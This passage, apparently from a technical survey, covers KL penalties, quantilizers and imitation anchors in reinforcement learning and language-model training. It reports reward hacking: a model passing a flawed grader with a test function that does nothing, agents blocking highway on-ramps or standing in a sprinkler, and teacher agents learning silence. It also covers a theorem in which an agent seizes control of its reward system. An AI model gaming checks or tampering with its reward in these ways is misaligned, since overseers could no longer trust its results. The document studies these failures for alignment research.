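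Cho and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy and reduced it steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 of 400,000 practice steps. Across six tasks, the success rate fell by an average of about 12 percentage points in the early phase, compared with 35 for Cal-QL. Final success averaged 96 percent, compared with 69 percent for Cal-QL.

They also tested a penalty for failing to imitate the old recordings, either keeping it fixed or reducing it to zero. The table gives success rates in percent and early drops in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

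| Imitation penalty | Kitchen, early drop | Kitchen, final success | Pen, early drop | Pen, final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and fixed | 22 | 57 | 7 | 93 |
| Strong, reduced to zero | 11 | 99 | 15 | 98 |
| Weak and fixed | 68 | 96 | 57 | 97 |
| Weak, reduced to zero | 69 | 99 | 62 | 95 |

On the kitchen task, the strong fixed penalty left the agents at 57 percent, although pretrained agents in the main experiments started at about 70 percent. Reducing the penalty allowed nearly perfect results. On the pen task, the fixed penalty gave the smallest early drop but a slightly lower final score. A weak penalty did little to prevent the early drop on either task. But on a maze task, raising the initial strength of the penalty that fell to zero worsened both the early drop and the final result.

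How long the anchor should last depends on the quality of the old policy. In Cho and colleagues' analysis, the performance lost by staying near the old policy is roughly the length of the anchored period multiplied by how far that policy falls short of the best one. A poor policy also has little worth protecting. The anchor did not help when the old policy almost never succeeded, as on a task that involved moving an object.

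Conservative UCB lets the learner depart further from the old policy when results justify it, but the penalty in *ANCHOR* falls on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much the agent has learned. Cho and colleagues also chose the best-performing schedule for each task from a small set. Someone deploying a single robot could not compare schedules without risking the failures the anchor is supposed to prevent. Their theory explains why anchoring can help but does not guarantee a limit on losses.

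*DeFlow* (2026) tested a penalty that adapts during training. On a puzzle task, the strongest fixed penalty scored 35 after offline training and 0 after practice. Weaker fixed penalties scored at most 7 offline, though most of them reached 100 with practice. The adaptive penalty scored 23 offline and 100 after practice. An error in the code squared the fixed penalties, so their stated strengths are unreliable, but none of the fixed settings tested did well in both phases.

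Some researchers remove the penalty as soon as practice begins. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) does so because keeping it might prevent the robot from adapting. That can be too late if offline training has already removed useful behavior. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that too much caution during offline training may suppress behaviors the agent needs later.

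In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared approaches in 63 settings. They predicted that staying close to the pretrained policy would work better when that policy outperforms the average run in the data, and that continuing to train on the old data would work better otherwise. The results matched this prediction in 45 settings and were the opposite in three.

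The pretrained policy was clearly better than its data in 32 settings. In 27 of these, it was better to drop the offline penalty and let the pretrained policy collect some new experience before further training. Keeping the penalty was better in the other five, where the policy was already close to the best possible. In another 23 settings, the policy was clearly worse than its data. In 13 of these, among methods that reused the old data, erasing what the network had learned and starting again beat continuing from the pretrained policy.

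### Losses that cannot be earned back

A margin works for website revenue because money earned on one day can make up for money lost on another. Wu and colleagues assume that no action has an average reward below zero, so the worst trial in the example leaves the learner short by only the 0.45 it needed for that round.

Now suppose the new action might break the website permanently, so that a failed trial would also cost the company all of its later revenue. To stay above 90 percent of the incumbent's total, the learner would first need to play nine incumbent rounds for every round that remained, counting the trial itself. With 10,000 rounds, it could not try the action until the last tenth, when little time would be left to benefit from a success. If the website had no planned end date, the learner could never try the action.

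Robot experiments often avoid this problem because the researchers can undo failures. Nair and colleagues tested AWAC on three real robots, each with a mechanism that automatically reset the scene before every attempt. Cho and colleagues worked in simulation and did not test their method under hard safety constraints. A temporary drop in success does little harm under these conditions, but it could be unacceptable for a robot working near people.

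In medicine, the margin can also hide serious harm to a few patients because it is an average. And if a treatment's side effects take five years to appear, the learner may count its early results as successes and give it to many more patients before the margin shows any loss.

A smaller α reduces the number of trials but does not make each one less dangerous. If a single failure would be irreversible, the learner needs evidence from a source other than its own trials, such as a mentor who already knows which actions are safe.

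## KL penalties and errors in the reward

There is no direct measure of how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers learn a reward from human judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are a *proxy reward*, which training optimizes in place of what the developers want.

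The comparisons mostly cover the kind of text the language model already writes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that maximizing a learned reward is risky if that reward matches the true one only on the model's typical samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A language model trained on that reward may then keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping.

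Developers can generate as many unusual answers as they like, but they have few human judgments of them, so the evidence is thin in a different way than in the clinic. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to text on which the reward model is probably accurate. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this penalty as widely adopted.

### True reward rises and then falls

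Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the results with the gold model.

They optimized with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

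With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This is *overoptimization*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty per nat of KL divergence. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. Using a larger language model hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

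Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle closer to the original model, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty helps by limiting how far the model moves, and developers still have to find the right distance.

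*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But the right distance in nats depends on the method. In the original experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n sampling before its gold score peaked. The gold model also stood in for people, so the experiments do not capture differences between what people choose in comparisons and what they want.

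### How far the comparisons can take a model

A KL penalty does not automatically weaken as evidence accumulates. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the permitted distance should grow with the number of human comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy trained on M comparisons can improve on the reference by at most

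σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit. If p is 1, this happens at about 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies moving about 2.3 nats further. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the limit on improvement by only 37 percent.

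Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. When the labels had no random errors, the square root of ln M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. A straight line in M explained at most 57 percent. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fit about as well. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so their rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

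### Rare errors with very large scores

The average distance from the reference can be small even if the new policy makes one very rare output much more common. Suppose the reference model writes a certain meaningless text with probability e^−20, or about two in a billion. Ordinary answers score around zero, but the reward model mistakenly gives this text 10,000. Raising its probability to 0.01 costs

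0.01 × ln(0.01/e^−20) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/(1 − e^−20)) ≈ 0.144 nats.

The average proxy reward rises by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, although the model's answers have become slightly worse. If the penalty is 1 per nat, it subtracts only 0.14 from that gain.

Raising the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. The formula for the best penalized policy would still give the meaningless text a probability of one half at a penalty of 500 per nat. The odds of an ordinary answer that is better by 1 would then rise by only 0.2 percent, so the penalty would block almost all useful learning and still allow the error.

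Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if

e^(tx) × P(score > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

A distribution of scores has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example. Otherwise, the tail is light, as with the normal distribution.

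The table shows the KL divergence that results from making scores above x more common. In the heavy-tailed example, the original probability of a score above x is 1/x³, and the change in each row raises the average reward by about 150. In the light-tailed example, the original probability is e^−x, and each change raises the average reward by about 100.

| Score x | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
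|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 nats | about 100 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0031 nats | about 100 nats |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.00004 nats | about 100 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same average gain with less and less KL divergence by targeting rarer, larger scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy can exceed any chosen average proxy reward while staying within any KL limit above zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with very small KL divergence from the reference can gain almost nothing in true reward. They call this combination "catastrophic Goodhart," after the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The result does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

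The positive result does require the error and the true reward to be independent. It also assumes that both have light tails, that the true reward has no upper limit, and that the proxy reward is continuous. Under these assumptions, the true reward of the policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward grows without limit as the weight on the KL penalty approaches zero.

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on answer quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which normally distributed errors affect only answers of middling quality. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to middling answers with large errors, so raising the proxy score further stops improving the answers. They suspect that a similar link between errors and quality explains the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

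El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimizing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the measure's error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and gives an example of harm. In this example, the goal can never fall below zero, and the errors are heavy-tailed and linked to the goal. Pushing the measure ever higher then drives the goal's average to zero.

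### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, and Starling's scores on 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model did too. Starling's scores on 30,000 passages of random text were harder to classify, but the Llama passages are a better guide to how developers use such models.

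Because ordinary sampling rarely finds extreme scores, the researchers searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. A model that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. In the example of the meaningless text, a divergence of 0.144 nats was enough for a gain of 100. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse errors.

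The theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but training may not find it. A model would produce a text of probability e^−20 only once in about 485 million answers, on average. Training might still find the policy gradually if similar but more probable texts also earned inflated scores.

Light tails in the total reward suggest light-tailed errors, but they do not show that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

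They note that a bounded reward would prevent the catastrophic case. In the example, capping scores at 10 would reduce the meaningless text's gain from 100 to 0.1. But a cap can introduce its own errors. If a stock-trading system's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the system has no incentive to avoid a much larger loss.

### Quantilizers: a limit on every outcome

The meaningless text becomes almost 5 million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.144 nats because it averages the logarithm of such ratios. A limit on each ratio would prevent this. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with such a limit, called the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

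A quantilizer ranks the incumbent's possible actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the incumbent's behavior. It then picks among these at random, in the same proportions as the incumbent. If q is 0.01, actions that made up 1 percent of the incumbent's behavior now make up all of the quantilizer's, so each becomes 100 times as likely. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely, however high its proxy reward.

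The meaningless text would therefore have a probability of at most two in 10 million, and its false score would add only about 0.002 to the average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the incumbent, 32 times that of the policy that produced the text 1 percent of the time, so the safer policy is the larger departure by this measure.

Whether the limit is useful depends on how often the incumbent causes harm. With q = 0.01, the worst case is as follows:

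| Incumbent's rate of harm | Highest possible rate for the quantilizer |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | Every time |

If the proxy reward's ranking had nothing to do with harm, the rate of harm would not change. The worst case occurs when the proxy ranks every harmful action near the top. If the incumbent causes harm once in 100 actions, those actions could then make up the entire top 1 percent, and the guarantee would be worthless. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 could be unacceptable for a system that acts thousands of times a day. If the system applies the rule separately to each of two decisions, a harmful pair can become 10,000 times as likely.

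The limit also depends on knowing what the existing policy does in rare cases. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that developers would need a source of actions they could sample many times without getting a bad one. A model trained to imitate careful people might occasionally imitate a careless one, and ranking many samples would make a careless action more likely to be chosen.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It can raise an answer's probability at most n-fold, because an answer must be among the n samples to be chosen. Yet Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with this method too. Limiting how much an answer's probability can rise can keep rare, disastrous answers unlikely, but selection can still favor common answers with inflated scores.

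Recent work tries to reduce that second problem by selecting less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the amount of selection at which the true reward peaks. If selecting by the proxy always lowers the true reward, it is best not to select at all. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that robot models also choose overestimated actions more often as the number of candidates grows. It tests a softer rule that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates.

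### When quantilizing is better than imitation

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the incumbent k on average, the quantilizer's true reward is at least

its average proxy reward − k/q.

No other method can guarantee more in this setting. If the hidden harm is 0.01 on average, it could rise to 0.1 at q = 0.1 and to 1 at q = 0.01. If proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top 10 percent average about 1.75 above the mean and the top 1 percent about 2.67. Subtracting the possible harm leaves a guaranteed gain of about 1.65 at q = 0.1 and 1.67 at q = 0.01. If the average harm were 0.1 instead, the guaranteed gain at q = 0.1 would be about 0.75, but at q = 0.01 the possible harm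 would be 10, far more than the gain of 2.67.

The guarantee no longer holds if hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good or bad. The incumbent could then have rare, enormous harms that are offset by rare, enormous benefits, and selecting by proxy reward might remove the benefits and keep the harms. Only exact imitation has a guarantee in that case.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged hopper was supposed to move forward, but its proxy reward measured how far it leaned. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, but its proxy reward measured how far right it was. The third was a pinball game with a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points.

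Quantilizers earned a higher true reward than full optimization of the proxy on all three tasks. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopper task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the guarantee. The quantilizers were networks that imitated the best recorded runs, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

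### Small changes in action, large changes in situation

KL penalties usually compare the probabilities of actions in each situation, so they can stay small while the situations the system reaches gradually change. Suppose a controller gives an insulin dose half the time, and a new policy lowers that to 40 percent. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision, but over 100 decisions the patient receives about 40 doses instead of 50 and may develop dangerously high blood sugar.

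Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing differences in how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which for a new policy and a reference is

χ² = average over the new policy of ( new/ref − 1 ).

The χ² divergence uses the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm. It is about 48,500 for the policy that writes the meaningless text 1 percent of the time and 99 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01, whereas the quantilizer has the larger KL divergence.

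Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the incumbent. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the incumbent. They prove that the true reward cannot fall if the gain in proxy reward is at least

σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the incumbent.

In the example of the meaningless text, suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the error is independent of them, and writing the text does not change the true reward. The error is so rare that the correlation between the true and proxy rewards is still 0.91, which would make the proxy look reliable. The penalty for raising the text's probability to 0.01 is 0.454 × 220, or about 100, which exactly cancels the false gain.

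The researchers compared the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded high average speed, and the unpenalized policy achieved it by blocking highway on-ramps. The insulin proxy put too much weight on saving money, and the pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions. In a small gridworld, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth setting was a chatbot trained on a learned reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

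| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |
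| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the severe failures seen without one. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, however, the action-based penalties barely improved on the incumbent. The more precise situation-based penalty closed about 86 percent of the gap between the incumbent and a policy trained on the true reward for insulin, but only 11 percent for the pandemic.

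These comparisons use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. Someone with only a proxy could not choose the strength this way, although the situation-based and χ² penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths. The situation-based penalties are harder to use because a separate network has to estimate how the situations differ. A χ² variant that compared only situations, not actions, did worse than the action-based penalties on the traffic task.

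For a chatbot that answers a single message, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because its answer does not affect what it sees next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for models trained over several turns or with tools, where an early action can change every later situation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition of a correlated proxy.

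### Anchoring only the default behavior

A recent experiment shows both the protection and the drawback of an ordinary KL penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed automatic grader. The model could earn full reward for a wrong solution by supplying its own test function that did nothing.

During training, the model received an instruction describing it as a programmer. The researchers compared an ordinary KL penalty with one that applied only to the model's behavior when it had no special instruction. They tested each model under four instructions, including one that prohibited cheating. The table shows the range of average results across these instructions.

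| Method | Correct solutions | Cheating with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37–43% | 0% |
| No anchor | 43–45% | 42–55% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 39–42% | 0% |
| KL penalty on default behavior | 43–45% | 0–0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the cheating but also most of the improvement in accuracy. Anchoring only the default behavior prevented nearly all the cheating and kept the improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this anchor discourages cheating across contexts, so the model has fewer chances to discover the trick and earn reward for it during training.

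The evidence on cheating is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, and training with no anchor and no special instruction had not raised it. The task was also favorable to anchors in two ways. Cheating earned no more than an honest solution, so there were no enormous false rewards, and the original model never cheated.

Other researchers try to make the reward more reliable instead of keeping the model close to its starting point. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the estimated reward of unusual answers, which is a form of pessimism. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where the reward is more accurate and reports better results than with a KL penalty.

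## KL penalties to an imitation of a trusted policy

A KL penalty is only as trustworthy as the behavior it measures distance from. Developers may want a language model to stay close to what careful people would write, but they don't know how likely those people are to write any given word. Instead, they train a reference model to predict the people's text and penalize distance from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent can stay close to such an imitation while doing things the people would never do.

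SPIBB has a similar weakness when it must estimate the incumbent's probabilities from records. Errors in a reference model can do more damage, because training for reward favors high-scoring actions to which the model assigns too much probability.

### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues make the basic point with a coin. Suppose a trusted person always plays tails, and the imitation gives heads a probability of 1 percent. The person's behavior is very close to the imitation:

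KL(person ‖ imitation) = 1 × ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats.

If the new policy copies the imitation exactly, its divergence from the imitation is zero. But it then plays heads 1 percent of the time, which the person never does, so its divergence from the person is infinite.

The new policy's divergence from the person can stay infinite however small the other two divergences are. For any limit ε between 0 and 1, let the imitation and the new policy both play heads with probability ε/2. The person's divergence from the imitation is then −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, and the new policy's divergence from the imitation is still zero. But the new policy's divergence from the person is still infinite. Two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart, but KL divergence has no such bound.

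Imitations are usually trained to predict people, which makes the problem likely. This training reduces KL(people ‖ imitation), which hardly penalizes the model for giving 1 percent probability to an action that nobody takes. An agent that exploits this error by playing heads every time has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitation.

In a familiar situation, more records reduce the problem. One simple rule gives an action that has never occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2). If heads has never occurred, always playing it would incur a KL penalty of 6.9 nats after 1,000 trials and 13.8 nats after a million. In a new situation there are no trials, so the imitation has to extrapolate from what people did elsewhere.

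### What a careful imitation cannot rule out

The main theorem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* concerns an idealized imitation that considers every computer program that might describe how people choose their actions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, gives each program a starting weight of 2^−(length in bits), so shorter programs count for more. It then raises the weights of programs that predict the recorded actions well and takes a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

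Suppose an agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House, and the records contain nothing similar. One program behaves as the recorded people do. Another does the same until the first such email, then pursues as much reward as possible. Both programs predict every recorded action equally well, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the second is Δ bits longer, it has 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

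Every program the imitation considers has a partner that switches in this way. Together, the partners give the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. The agent can therefore adopt that behavior for the rest of its life at a total cost of about Δ × ln 2 nats or less. The theorem states a slightly looser bound, in which

Δ = d + K(reward) + K(event) + K(target).

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and d is a constant for the instructions that search for a good policy. The target is the level of reward the policy aims for, multiplied by the probability the imitation gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that this last term is hard to interpret, but the level of reward can be adjusted to make the product easier to describe.

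The bound is lowest when the reward and the new event are both simple to describe, and adding up rewards takes a very short program. The bound also does not grow with how long the agent runs. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the KL divergence would be up to 693 nats, far more than a developer would allow for one short answer. But an agent allowed to diverge by an average of 0.1 nats per *token*, which is a word or part of a word, could reach that total after about 7,000 tokens.

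An agent that finds the best policy within its KL limit must expect at least as much reward as this switching policy would earn. Whether that is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider a capable agent that can permanently secure the highest reward only by taking control of the system that issues it. If the reward were correct, the theorem would be good news, because the penalty would leave room for large improvements.

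### Why more records help so slowly

The number of records used to train the imitation does not appear in Δ, so more training data does not directly allow a looser KL limit. More records help only by leaving fewer simple events that could trigger a switch, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They also point out that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

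They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. Simple new events never run out because counting can always define another one. The agent's billionth action, for example, is new when it happens, and describing its trillionth takes hardly any more words. By contrast, Aouad and colleagues' rule for human comparisons let the permitted distance grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which was already slow.

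Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 would let an agent move 10 percentage points of probability to the action with the highest expected reward, even if the trusted people never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. With a perfect imitation and a KL limit, the probability of actions that people never take stays at zero.

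### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the reference model. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

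An ordinary per-token KL penalty proved hard to tune. A low penalty failed to constrain the agent once it found a strategy that earned a lot of reward, and a high one kept it from learning anything. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a set KL divergence over the whole conversation, and gradually raised this limit during training, to 10 nats for four agents and 20 nats for three. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

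The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. Suppose a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and earns at most 1. Five silent exchanges of 10 tokens each would earn 2.5 in the same space.

The agents used a large part of their KL limit in the first few replies to start the silence. After several empty turns, the reference model assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing added very little KL divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also used some of it to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. A limit of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the agent did not always keep the student quiet.

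The researchers then used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows which teacher it usually chose and how often, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| Original model and 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
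| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A KL limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always produce a pattern that the reference model produces in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues did not check the training data, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the people in the training data than from the model of them.

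Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, which lowered the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Behavior can therefore change completely even when the average per token is low, and they advise developers to watch the total.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues say it does not confirm that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple. Silence was simple and probably earned the most reward, but earning the most reward was not what made it simple. They add that the reference model and the training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes, and that Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator.

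The reward also made this exploit unusually easy, since scoring empty replies at zero would have removed it. An ordinary KL penalty completely prevented cheating in Zhao and colleagues' programming task, where the original model never cheated. The two results are compatible if the penalty's effectiveness depends on how readily the reference model continues a bad pattern once it has started.

### An imitation that is too sure of itself

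An imitation can also give too little probability to good actions that the people happened not to demonstrate. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots trained with a KL penalty for departing from an imitation of an expert. For each situation, the imitation gives a normal distribution over movements, and a neural network learns its mean and spread from the demonstrations.

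The network's predicted actions should have a wide spread away from the demonstrations, where it has no evidence about what the expert would do. But on a task in which a robotic hand opens a door, the spread was fairly small near the demonstrations and close to zero elsewhere. Training rewards the network for fitting the demonstrations and does not penalize false confidence about other situations.

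If the robot's policy and the imitation have the same spread, the KL divergence between them is

(difference between their means)² / (2 × spread²).

A difference of 1 gives 0.5 nats when the spread is 1, but 50 nats when it is 0.1 and 5,000 nats when it is 0.01. When the spread is this small, the penalty overwhelms the reward and pulls the robot toward the imitation's prediction in the situations where that prediction is worst. Rudner and colleagues found that this made practice slow and unstable and led to worse final policies.

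Setting a minimum spread keeps the penalty from exploding, but it doesn't weaken the penalty where the imitation is less reliable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts from similar recorded situations and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. This weakened the penalty in situations unlike the demonstrations, and their method clearly outperformed the best earlier ones on several walking and hand tasks.

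This remedy conflicts with the one implied by Cohen and colleagues' theorem. A wide spread in new situations lets the agent follow its reward. That helped these robots because their reward was right, but an agent with a wrong reward could do things the expert would never do. The demonstrations do not show whether the reward is right, so someone has to supply more information about the new situation.

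### Acting only where plausible models agree

One way to get that information is to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that hands a decision to a human *mentor* when its models of that person disagree. At each step it works as follows:

1. Weight each model of the mentor by its starting weight and by how well it has predicted the mentor's past choices.
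2. Keep the models that are still plausible.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the mentor, who then chooses the action.

Suppose two models with equal weight remain plausible:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Action b | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
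| Action c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | – | 0.20 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitation would use the average of the models' probabilities. An agent trained for reward could then take action c every time while diverging from the imitation by only 3 nats, even if Model 1 is correct and the mentor would never take c. If the imitation instead used the lowest probability that any model gives each action, any use of c would make the divergence infinite. In a completely new situation, where one model is certain the mentor would take a and the other is certain of b, this imitator always asks for help.

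This repairs the problem with the coin. If the true model of the mentor is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. Each ratio new/imitator is then at least as large as new/mentor, so

KL(new ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(new ‖ mentor).

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the mentor too. Cohen and colleagues proposed using this imitator as the reference in their 2024 paper. They describe the change as avoiding anything the mentor might not do, rather than only what the mentor certainly wouldn't do.

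The guarantee depends on the true model staying in the set of plausible models. A model is in this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above it. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its starting weight. If that starting weight is one in a billion, a 99 percent guarantee requires α to be below one in 100 billion. Lowering α keeps more models in the set, which makes the imitator safer but makes it ask more often.

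The mentor may behave randomly, and the world never has to reset, which matters for an agent that can't start over after crashing its car. The probability of asking the mentor falls toward zero, and the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, so the number of questions over T steps grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3). A thousand times as many steps would then mean at most about 100 times as many questions.

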